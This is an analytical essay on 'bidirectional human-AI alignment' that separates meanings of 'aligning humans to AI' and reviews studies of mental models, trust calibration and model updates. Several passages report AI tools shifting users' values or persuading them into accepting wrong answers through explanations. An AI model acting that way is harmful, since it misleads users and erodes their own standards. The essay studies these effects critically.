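# What "aligning humans to AI" can mean in bidirectional alignment frameworks

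## Background: AI alignment and the proposal to make it two-way

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend or value. In 1960, before AI alignment was a field, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who set a machine going and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Later definitions also require that the system produce the outcomes its creator or user intends without undesirable side effects for other individuals, groups or society.

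In practice, alignment mostly means changing the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people rate or rank a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The procedure is designed to resolve disagreements between the model and the raters by changing the model.

Some researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, think fitting AI to people is half of alignment. They propose bidirectional alignment, which also includes helping people adjust to AI. This added half is the human-to-AI direction. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea. It is a literature review with 24 authors from universities and technology companies.

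### What an AI system could be aligned with

"What people intend or value" combines several things that can differ from one another. Shen and colleagues, drawing largely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, list six candidate targets for alignment and name a difficulty with each.

| Target | What an aligned system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Nobody can spell out a broad aim completely, so the system will probably pursue a stand-in for it |
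| Intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Preferences | What the person's behaviour reveals that they prefer | People prefer some things that harm them, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances |
| Informed desires | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences that people actually show, and observation alone can't settle how |
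| Interests | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | A thing can be in someone's interest without their having any right to it, and different people's interests conflict |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Someone has to pick the values, and someone has to pick who does the picking |

Suppose a person tells a shopping assistant to repeat last week's grocery order, which included a birthday cake. An assistant that follows instructions literally orders a second cake, while one that follows intentions leaves it out. An assistant that follows revealed preferences adds the cigarettes this customer always ends up buying. One that follows informed desires leaves them out, because the customer would, on reflection, rather quit. An assistant that serves the customer's interests might leave them out even for someone who has thought it over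 and wants to smoke. One that follows values also considers questions beyond the customer's own good, such as whether the coffee was produced with forced labour.

Shen and colleagues choose the last row, human values, as the goal of alignment. They follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of acting that holds across situations and guides how someone chooses and judges. A preference is a ranking of options at a given time, and is less general and less stable, so choosing values gives AI a relatively stable target.

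The framework calls for pluralistic alignment, in which AI systems align with the differing values of the people and groups they affect rather than with one agreed list. To show the range of these values, it lists 69 examples under twelve types. Ten of the types are Schwartz's, including security, tradition and benevolence. The other two, usability and human-likeness, cover what people want from AI as a tool. The list includes loyalty and protecting the environment, which none of the collected papers had studied.

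### How the review arrived at two directions

The review began with 34,213 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024 and mostly from the main conferences in HCI, natural language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,136. The team then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six research questions and met its other criteria. Thirteen researchers marked relevant passages and gave them short labels. The project lead and one of the other twelve read each paper. The team built its framework from the labels, and two people then recorded which parts of the framework each paper addressed. They agreed 78% of the time, a figure not adjusted for agreement by chance.

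The review's six questions determined what it could find. Four concern getting human values into AI: which values, how to measure them, how to build them in, and how to serve different groups. Another concerns how studies have improved people's understanding and evaluation of AI alignment, and the last concerns designing interfaces for collaboration. None covers how using AI changes what people do or want, so the choice of questions may explain some of the review's finding that AI's influence on human behaviour and social relationships "remains largely unexplored". The research team did go back to two AI ethics conferences for topics they had missed, and they say the review isn't exhaustive. It is better evidence about how computing researchers divide up the subject than about how people adapt to AI.

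The resulting definition has two parts. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI, to support them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". The people considered include those who never use AI but may be affected by it. Each part has two research questions. Those for aligning humans to AI are how people might learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and how people and society change their behaviour in response to it.

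This definition covers changes in people's thinking and behaviour, but not in their values. Values appear in the other direction of the framework, as what AI should match. Yet the argument for adding a second direction relies partly on the claim that values change too.

### The case against a one-way view

Shen and colleagues argue that many harms emerge only when people use a system, so developers who inspect the model by itself will miss them. They cite an experiment by Shen and Huang in which people had to find an AI system's errors using the explanations it displayed for its outputs. These people did not find the explanations useful, although developers and researchers had judged them effective.

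This argument is a good reason to test AI with the people who will use it, but a weaker reason to align people to AI. A developer who learns that an explanation doesn't help can write a better one without users having to change.

The authors also object to the timescale of existing alignment work. They write that long-term alignment research tends to be about future systems with human or superhuman abilities, and they contrast their own approach with short tests before release. Long-term research and pre-release tests both leave out the years of ordinary use, when the authors want people to have the power to spot risky behaviour in a deployed system and stop it.

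The human-to-AI direction has more to offer here. People who are meant to catch an AI's mistakes have to know what those mistakes look like, and retraining the model doesn't teach them that. They need this knowledge more as AI systems take on work that is hard for people to check, a problem known as scalable oversight. Most of the collaboration studies in the review assumed an assistant less capable than its user, and its authors expected in 2024 that this might not last. Still, someone could accept all of this and deny that it adds a second direction, because if people learn about AI to keep it in line with their values, the learning is a means to alignment in the old sense.

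The authors also argue that using AI changes people themselves by influencing how they think and act, "which in turn alters their values when interacting with AI". A one-way view that treats human aims as fixed would then align AI with aims people no longer hold. They quote a broader claim by Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues, that using technology "changes who we are and how we think" and that the changed people go on to make further technology.

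Their example is narrower than the claim. Li and colleagues found that AI assistance changed how people perceived their writing, how they went about it and how well they did, but all of this could happen without any change in a person's values in Schwartz's sense. The same caution applies to "criteria drift", which *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on refining prompts for language models, presents alongside bidirectional alignment. Shankar and colleagues found that people who judge a model's outputs revise their standards as they see more of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write the standards down in advance, but a standard for a good summary is very different from a belief about how to live.

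Even if the stronger claim is true, it would show that values change without settling what anyone should do about it. One response is to keep updating the AI, and the paper recommends forecasting how human values might evolve and preparing systems to adapt. Another is to protect people from changes they would not endorse. A third is to help the change along. The choice matters because the paper makes human values the goal of alignment. If using an AI system changes its users' values, the system helps set the standard by which they will judge it.

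### How the wording changed, 2024 to 2026

The proposal has gone through several versions, and the name for its second half has changed. In the 2024 review it was "aligning humans to AI", and the stated aim was to help individuals and society adjust cognitively and behaviourally.

In late April 2025, a discussion group at CHI, the main HCI conference, and a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, took the idea to a wider audience. Over 100 people filled the discussion group's room, and the workshop drew more than 100 submissions. For the discussion group, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, described existing alignment research as AI-centred, static and unidirectional. In the workshop's description, also titled *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) presented alignment as a reciprocal process "with both humans and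 AI systems adapting over time". Most of the methods they listed were ways of training AI, as one would expect at a machine learning conference.

People outside the group that coined the term soon began using it. By October 2025, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* was using "bidirectional alignment" to cover work on explanations that discourage overreliance, on people's mental models of AI (their working ideas of how a system behaves), and on experts who negotiate with AI recommendations. All of this work is about how people understand and judge AI, not about changing what they value.

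The review reappeared as a position paper at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in December 2025. In *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) described "aligning humans with AI" as supporting "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to rapidly advancing technology. The change from "to" to "with" probably matters little, since the same abstract also speaks of aligning AI "with human values", although aligning one thing "to" another does suggest that the second stays still. The difference between the objects of the two phrases is more telling. AI is to be aligned with a particular feature of people, their values, but the phrase about aligning humans doesn't name any feature of AI for them to fit. At the same conference, on 2 December, Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) gave a tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment*, whose title doesn't specify a direction.

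A larger change came with the next CHI workshop, scheduled for 15 April 2026 (CHI 2026, 2025). In the December 2025 proposal for it, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) wrote that alignment requires "empowering humans to critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems". In the 2024 review, recalibration applied to people, and meant adjusting a user's picture of an AI system, and trust in it, to match the system's abilities and record. In the workshop proposal, people recalibrate the AI, and one stated goal is to let them do so in real time, which gives them more control than the earlier wording did.

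"Evolve alongside" describes a more open-ended process than adjusting to something. An adjustment has an endpoint, because one can ask whether it has succeeded, but two things can evolve alongside each other indefinitely and in any direction, and the phrase gives no test of whether they have done it well. The proposal says that human and societal values should ground the process, but it leaves open which values those should be, listing this among the questions for participants to discuss.

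The newest version of the proposal, *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems* (Shen, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), drops "bidirectional" from its title. The workshop is due to take place on 11 December 2026, and its organisers include the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song. In engineering, two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other changes. The term describes mutual influence but doesn't specify which side should adapt to the other.

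## Four meanings in one phrase, and how to tell them apart

The names for the human-to-AI direction have changed more than its contents. The 2024 review's detailed list of those contents shows that "aligning humans to AI" covers several different activities. Some give people more accurate beliefs about AI, some change how people work, and quite a few don't adapt people to AI.

### What Shen and colleagues put under the phrase

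Shen and colleagues split each research question into sub-questions, then into "dimensions", and finally into codes, which are short labels for topics that papers cover. The two questions about aligning humans to AI have 13 dimensions and 42 codes in total. In their December 2025 tutorial, they again gave 27 dimensions for both directions combined, so the list seems not to have grown since the 2024 text.

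Eleven of the codes cover how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. Four concern learning how AI works: AI literacy (the basic competence a non-technical person needs), training courses, making sense of a system's mechanisms, and explanations of particular outputs. Three concern trust and reliance, including whether to adopt an AI tool. Two concern ethics, specifically how people notice problems such as bias and how they audit systems already in use. The last two are grouped under "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI".

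That heading refers only to matching people's trust to the system's record, though out of context it could mean making people think as the AI does. For example, someone who discovers that a translation tool fails on legal documents and stops using it for contracts has recalibrated in this sense. Her beliefs now fit the facts about the tool, so she accepts fewer of its outputs.

The other 31 codes are about how people and society change their behaviour and react to AI. Eleven of them cover collaboration, in which AI can be an assistant that helps people write prompts or build prototypes, a partner to which people delegate tasks, or a tutor in programming or public speaking. Another twelve cover AI's effects and society's reactions, including creativity, employment and regulation. The remaining eight are ways of evaluating all this.

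The table sorts the codes by what changes in the person. Shen and colleagues don't sort them this way, and a few codes could fit in another category. Training courses, for instance, teach people to use AI as well as to understand it.

| What changes in the person | Codes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: beliefs about how AI works | AI literacy, training courses, sensemaking, explanations, updating mental models | 5 |
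| Critical evaluation: judgements about AI and its outputs | Trust, reliance, selective adoption, ethical concerns, auditing, recalibrating trust, deciding when to accept AI's advice | 7 |
| Behaviour change: skills and ways of working | Specifying requests, prompting, prototyping, working with autonomous agents, reciprocal learning, delegation, AI-mediated tasks, co-design, two kinds of tutoring | 10 |
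| Value change: lasting beliefs about what is worth pursuing | None | 0 |
| None of these | Eight kinds of impact, four kinds of reaction, eight kinds of evaluation | 20 |

The two codes closest to value change are "Shifts in AI Acceptance", which covers attitudes towards AI over time, and "Impacts on Social Relationship and Norms", which includes changes in cultural norms. Both describe effects on people, and Shen and colleagues propose neither as a goal. Values come up more often in the surrounding text. Their account of this direction opens with a quotation about AI agents influencing people's "underlying intentions and strategies". Later, under the heading of adapting humans and society to AI, they call AI's impact on human values uncertain and ask for continuous study of it.

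The tutorial takes a more cautious view. It lists four roles that people have in alignment. They design AI systems, oversee them, collaborate with them, and are influenced by them. It describes people in the last role as vulnerable to persuasion, bias and manipulation. Influence of this kind is a hazard, and the tutorial doesn't present it as a desirable adaptation.

Value change should still count as one of the phrase's meanings. Part of the argument for a second direction of alignment is the claim that using AI changes people's values, and someone who hears only "aligning humans to AI" could reasonably take it to include values.

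### Topics that don't fit people to AI

Regulation is the clearest example of a topic that fits none of the four readings. People write laws about AI to constrain AI systems and the companies that make them. If a law requires hiring tools to pass a bias test, a tool that fails has to change, so the law aligns AI to humans. Responsible-AI checklists also align AI to humans, as does monitoring that gives people more control over algorithmic decisions. Shen and colleagues put regulation under "Reaction to AI Advancement", which is a fair description but doesn't make regulation a way of aligning humans.

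A study of AI's impact, such as one on job losses, measures an effect of AI. Nobody in it is trying to fit workers to AI, and the number of jobs lost wouldn't show whether an attempt at alignment had worked. Such a study can help people decide what to change, but that decision is a separate step. The evaluation codes have even less to do with alignment, since one of them, "Statistical Analysis", just means regression and similar methods.

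The oddest placement is in the plans for future research, where Shen and colleagues include under "aligning humans to AI" a call for interfaces that draw out people's values, either by asking about them in conversation or by picking up implicit signals. The information is meant for AI to act on, so the system changes rather than the person. Elsewhere the review puts techniques for specifying values under aligning AI to humans, where they plainly belong.

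The proposal can be read more charitably. The authors note that people often struggle to say what they want from an AI, and good questions can help them work it out. But a person who does this is trying to get her own values right, not to fit the AI that asked the questions.

Almost half the codes, then, are about people and AI but not about fitting people to AI. A long list of topics is therefore weak evidence for a distinct second direction of alignment. This doesn't mean that half of the literature is irrelevant, since the share of codes isn't the share of papers.

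### Four questions to ask of an alignment claim

Telling the meanings apart requires knowing both what changes in the person and what standard the change is meant to meet. Someone who learns programming from an AI tutor changes, but her aim is to write code that works, not to fit the AI that teaches her.

The bidirectional alignment literature doesn't supply a test for separating such cases. The one proposed here asks four questions of any claim to align one thing to another:

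1. What does the process adjust?
2. What standard should the adjusted thing fit?
3. Who makes the adjustment?
4. What would count as failure?

Each of these questions has an answer in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers adjust a model's weights to fit the judgements of human raters, and they have failed if the raters still dislike the model's answers. Critics can object to the choice of raters, or to using ratings at all, but it's clear what they are objecting to.

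In "aligning humans to AI", the answers to the first two questions are "humans" and "AI", which are too vague to be much use. A person has beliefs, habits and values, and an AI system has a way of working, outputs, and requirements for its inputs. The phrase covers both fitting someone's beliefs to the way a system works and fitting her values to its outputs, which are very different.

The phrase also leaves open who decides on the adjustment. A doctor who chooses to study a diagnostic tool before relying on it is in a different position from one whose hospital orders her to follow it, even if both end up working the same way.

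The question about failure may be the hardest for the framework. If any change in a person who uses AI counts as adaptation, then both someone who masters a system and someone who gives up arguing with it have adapted. In their proposal for the CHI 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues list how to measure bidirectional alignment among the research questions for participants, so they recognise that this is unsettled.

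Some of the review's labels make failure harder to see. Shen and colleagues use "Trustworthiness" for whether people decide to trust a system, and "AI Reliability" for how far people rely on it. In ordinary English, both words describe the system itself. An alignment claim needs to cover both the system and people's response to it, because trust is well placed only when the system deserves it. If the same word is used for both, a rise in trust can look like an improvement even when the system is no better.

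A claim can pass this test and still be objectionable. Suppose a company plans to show its staff an AI's decisions every day until they share the priorities behind them, and will count continued disagreement as failure. The plan passes because the company has specified what it will adjust, to what standard, who will do it and how it could fail. A further question is whether the person's own values remain the standard for judging whether the arrangement succeeds.

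They need not be the immediate standard. When someone corrects a false belief about a tool, the immediate standard is how the tool works. But she wants an accurate belief so that she can use the tool, or refuse to, for her own purposes.

### Direction of fit

A philosophical distinction called direction of fit helps answer why changing a value should be any worse than changing a belief. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle uses it to classify what people do in speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising, and explains it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book on intention.

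A man goes to the supermarket with a shopping list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave, the two lists are identical, but the shopper should make his purchases match his list, while the detective should make his list match what the shopper took.

The difference shows in how each man corrects a mistake. Suppose both lists say "bacon" but the shopper bought pork chops. The detective can correct his list by changing "bacon" to "pork chops", but the shopper has to change what is in his basket. Thompson (1998) draws the same contrast in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*.

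Philosophers also apply the idea to states of mind. A belief is like the detective's list, and someone who finds that it doesn't match the world should change the belief. A desire is like the shopper's list, because it calls for a change in the world.

Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, argues that the distinction is less clear than it looks. If one person believes it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and the day stays dry, the world has failed to match what either had in mind. Searle separates the two cases by saying that the believer is "responsible" for the first mismatch and the world for the second. Kissine objects that this is a metaphor whose literal meaning nobody has explained. Searle also observes that people can correct a false belief by changing it, but can't fix an unmet desire by declaring it mistaken. Kissine accepts this as a description of how rational people behave,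 but not as an explanation of the difference. The description is probably enough for alignment, where the practical issue is which side people should change when they discover a mismatch.

By this distinction, someone who misunderstands an AI system should correct her understanding. If the system's output conflicts with her values, she should reject the output or get someone to fix the system. Changing her values to remove the conflict would be like crossing out "bacon" on the list after buying the pork chops, which would make the list match the basket but leave the person who wanted bacon without it.

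People do revise shopping lists for good reasons. A shopper who hears that the shop has recalled its bacon can cross it off, and someone might learn from an AI that a principle she holds has consequences she can't accept. But these reasons would apply whatever was already in the basket. The mere fact that an AI's output differs from what she values isn't that kind of reason.

A more serious difficulty is that the review borrows its definition of a value from Schwartz, who calls a value a kind of belief. Beliefs should fit the world, so perhaps values should too. On some philosophical views, there are facts about what is worth pursuing, and a person's values can be wrong about them. If so, her values should fit those facts. An AI might offer arguments or evidence about them, but something doesn't become worthwhile because a ranking tool rewards it.

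### "Aligned to" and "aligned with"

In the examples so far, one side should move and the other should stay put. "Aligned to" suggests this arrangement. Someone who aligns a picture to a door frame, for example, moves the picture. "Aligned with" may simply mean that two things match, regardless of which one moved.

The second sense has a precedent in psychology, where Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod used "alignment" to describe what happens between people in conversation. Each speaker tends to repeat words and sentence structures the other has just used, which helps the two of them arrive at a similar picture of what they are talking about. Two colleagues might start out calling the same room "the annexe" and "the back office" and end up both calling it "the annexe", even though neither name was the correct one.

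This kind of alignment passes the four-part test. Both speakers adjust their word choice, and the standard is shared understanding, so they have failed if one of them goes to the wrong room.

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, studied a similar process between people and software. Sixty-nine participants each played a naming game with a computer agent. The two players attended to the same object, but each had only part of the information about it. One proposed a name, and the other accepted or rejected it. In one version, the agent made this decision by checking how well each name predicted the category in which it had put the object. It accepted a proposed name with a probability of

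min(1, P(category given the proposed name) / P(category given the current name))

An agent that follows this rule always accepts a name that fits at least as well as its current one. If the new name fits half as well, the agent accepts it half the time. Other versions of the agent accepted every name or rejected every name.

The pairs became more accurate at categorising the objects. The agent with the comparison rule also developed names that reflected both players' observations more closely than those of an agent that learned only from its own. People's decisions to accept or reject names followed the same formula quite closely. The researchers treated neither player's proposals as authoritative, but the names could still be judged against what the two sets of observations together showed about the objects.

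After correcting for multiple comparisons, Okumura and colleagues found no significant difference between the agent that weighed each name and the agent that accepted every name. The experiment shows that a person and a machine can settle on shared names, but it doesn't show that the machine has to weigh what the person proposes.

Names are also an easy case, because it rarely matters which label an object gets as long as everyone uses the same one. Okumura and colleagues ask in their introduction whether people should enforce their existing "knowledge and values as the sole ground truth" for AI, but their experiment addresses only knowledge.

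It isn't enough for people's values to match an AI's, since either side could have changed to produce the match. If a hiring tool gives carers low scores, its developers could retrain it, or its users could come to think that carers deserve low scores. Both changes would bring the users and the tool into agreement, so someone who measured only agreement would have to call them equally successful.

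The choice of "to" or "with" doesn't by itself show which sense a writer means. In the tutorial by Shen and colleagues, the heading "Align Humans with AI" suggests a match between two sides, but in the definition below it, people are still the ones who change.

### One hiring manager, four readings

Suppose a hiring manager uses a tool that ranks applicants. She learns that it ranks people lower if they have gaps in their careers. She overrules it to interview a man who spent two years looking after his father. She rewrites her job adverts so the tool can parse them, replacing a description of the work with a list of skills under standard headings. After a year, she has come to see a career gap as a fault in a person. One could describe any of these changes as aligning her to the tool.

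| | Understanding | Critical evaluation | Behaviour change | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Her belief about how the tool treats gaps | Her decision to accept or reject a ranking | The way she writes adverts | Her view of people who have career gaps |
| **Standard** | How the tool really treats gaps | What she and her employer want in a colleague | The format that the tool can read | The tool's pattern of scoring |
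| **Who changes it** | She does, perhaps with the vendor's help | She does | She does, perhaps on her employer's orders | Possibly nobody on purpose |
| **Failure** | She wrongly predicts how it will rank people | She accepts bad rankings or overrules good ones | The tool misreads the adverts, or the adverts put off good applicants | Hard to say |
| **Do her values remain the standard?** | Yes | Yes | Only while the adverts serve her aims | No |

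Understanding best fits the phrase "aligning humans to AI", because the user's belief has to match the facts about the AI. Her new belief doesn't commit her to following the tool. She could act on it by complaining to the vendor or taking a second look at applicants near the bottom of the list.

When she overrules a ranking, she is judging the tool by what she wants in a colleague, so calling this "aligning her to the tool" gets the relation backwards. But overruling a ranking isn't a success in itself. If the job requires a current licence and the man's licence lapsed while he was at home, the low ranking may have been right by her own criteria, even if the tool used a crude method to produce it.

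The adverts are harder to classify. She gives up little by using standard headings, and she uses them because she wants the tool to find suitable people. But suppose the tool can match only qualifications and dates, so she stops asking for patience with anxious customers. She still values patience as much as before, but she no longer hires for it. Behaviour change can stop a person acting on their values without altering those values, which is why the answer in the table is conditional.

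The last change needs care to identify, because not every new opinion about career gaps is a new value. If she comes to think that people with gaps tend to resign early, she has a belief about applicants, which she could check against her company's records. Her opinion is much closer to a value in Schwartz's sense if she comes to think that people who take time out of work deserve less respect, and judges her friends and herself the same way, because it then guides her judgement across situations.

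The table doesn't give a clear failure for value change because the tool looks fine by her new standard. She overrules it less often and is happier with it, as she would be if the vendor had removed the penalty for gaps. User satisfaction, one of the measures Shen and colleagues list for human-AI collaboration, couldn't show on its own whether the tool had come to serve her values or had changed them. To find out, someone would need a record of what she counted as a good applicant before she started using the tool.

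Asking her whether the tool serves her values wouldn't help much either. She will say yes, and she'll be right about the values she has today. Judging the tool by her earlier values would catch the change, but it would also rule out changes for the better, and she may well have started with prejudices of her own. A more useful question is whether she would still endorse her new view of career gaps if she knew that a year of looking at the tool's rankings had produced it.

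## Understanding how AI works: fitting beliefs to the system

Someone who wants to understand an AI system is trying to make her beliefs about it true. Together, these beliefs form her mental model of the system. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that people build mental models by using a system, starting from what they already know and expect. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a person interpret what the system does, predict what it will do next and recognise its limits.

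### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) reproduced this process in a simple game, which they describe in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They hired online workers to label objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Players could accept Marvin's label or use a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would, on average, break even:

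0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

To make money, players had to work out when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a pattern, such as mislabelling every blue square. A player might lose 16 cents on a blue square, suspect all blue objects, then win on a blue circle and narrow her suspicion to blue squares. She could then compute the blue squares, accept everything else and average 3.2 cents an object.

The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so practice couldn't make players better at spotting defects, only at predicting Marvin. Their beliefs changed to fit Marvin's actual pattern of errors, as the detective's list should fit the shopper's basket. A player who trusted Marvin on a blue square had failed. Players formed beliefs about Marvin but didn't have to defer to it, and the best player knew exactly when to overrule it.

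She could do this without knowing anything about Marvin's inner workings. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, separates functional mental models, which cover how a system behaves, from structural ones, which cover how it works inside. The review also includes studies that fit neither type, in which people understand AI by analogy or as if it were a person.

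A functional model is enough to avoid losing money on blue squares, but a person who builds one from experience can include only the failures she notices. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) summarises a study of a word-guessing game in which Gero and colleagues found that people tend to revise their mental models when they meet anomalies. But some mistakes produce no visible anomaly. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files named in her .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of a project's shared history. If she is wrong, the agent may send sensitive data to an outside company. Its code could still work perfectly, so she would probably have to learn about the problem from someone else.

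Researchers use interviews, drawings, think-aloud sessions and prediction tests to find out what people believe about AI. Sanchez and colleagues warn that these methods rest on different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. Prediction tests have an advantage for judging alignment because they compare a belief with what the system does. A drawing may clearly show how someone imagines a chatbot, but a researcher still has to check whether that idea is correct. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, call the match between a mental model and the system's actual functioning "vital", since people rely on their mental model when they decide how to use the system.

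### The calibration gap

One part of a mental model is easy to score: how often a person expects the system to be right. The calibration gap is

person's confidence in an answer − system's actual accuracy on such answers

Suppose a traveller feels 90% sure of a chatbot's answers about train fares, and 70% of those answers are correct. Her calibration gap is 20 percentage points. If she felt only 60% sure, the gap would be −10 points, and she would probably waste time checking correct answers.

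A gap of zero doesn't mean she can spot the errors. If 70% of the answers are right and she feels 70% sure of each one, she is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 30% to check. A useful mental model needs both calibration, which is knowing the average error rate, and discrimination, which is knowing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses these terms to make the same distinction about AI models' own confidence.

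*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured both. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

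To score calibration, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged the size of the gap across bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error. Their discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
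|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
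| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations misjudged its accuracy by about 26 points on average, mostly by trusting it too much. They were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get a mix of easy and hard ones, they included more that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked 22 points overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2. Its accuracy was about the same on the full set (51%) as on the questions in the experiment (50%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

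The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, with different participants, in which the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, and both scores improved for all three models. This is a simulation because no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, but it suggests that people's beliefs about an AI can improve even if the people receive no training.

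It works only if the system's expressed confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. A user who took those statements at face value would have a calibration gap of 9 points.

The three models in the table are old, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The gap depends on what people expect as well as how accurate AI is, so better models won't necessarily close it.

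### When an update makes a true belief false

A mental model can become wrong without its owner making any mistake. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor with an AI system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Her belief was true and based on good evidence, but the update has made it false without her knowing.

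Bansal and colleagues tested this by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better after the update. For other players, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before, and these players did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

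To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers calculated its compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second model always performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model gets wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right.

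Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors when training the updated model. Developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though further gains reduced accuracy more. This method fits the AI to beliefs people already hold, so it belongs to the other direction of bidirectional alignment, aligning AI to humans.

Researchers have since found similar problems in language models. They call an error a negative flip if the older model got the same case right. In *MUSCLE* (2024), negative flip rates exceeded 60% for some combinations of update and task, and a training method designed to preserve old successes reduced them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Newer versions disagreed with human judges on some documents that older versions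 had judged correctly, even when overall agreement rose. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal way to predict which answers an update will make wrong.

Users may not know that an update has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that companies that run language models online can change a model's weights or safety policies without changing its version. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who use chatbots for emotional support typically have no record of what changed and no way to decline the change.

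People seem to experiment again when they know a model is new. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that how people phrased requests settled within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured how people wrote and not what they believed. Those who switched had also chosen the new model themselves. Someone whose model changes without notice has no such reason to explore, so teaching people how a system works isn't enough unless somebody also tells them when it changes.

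### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation of an AI's answer is supposed to improve the user's mental model, but it can make her more confident without doing so. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase stating the model's confidence.

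In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw only the answers, and others also saw an argument that each answer was correct. The argument raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. With about 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers amounts to roughly four judgements, so it is weak evidence that the arguments made people accept more errors.

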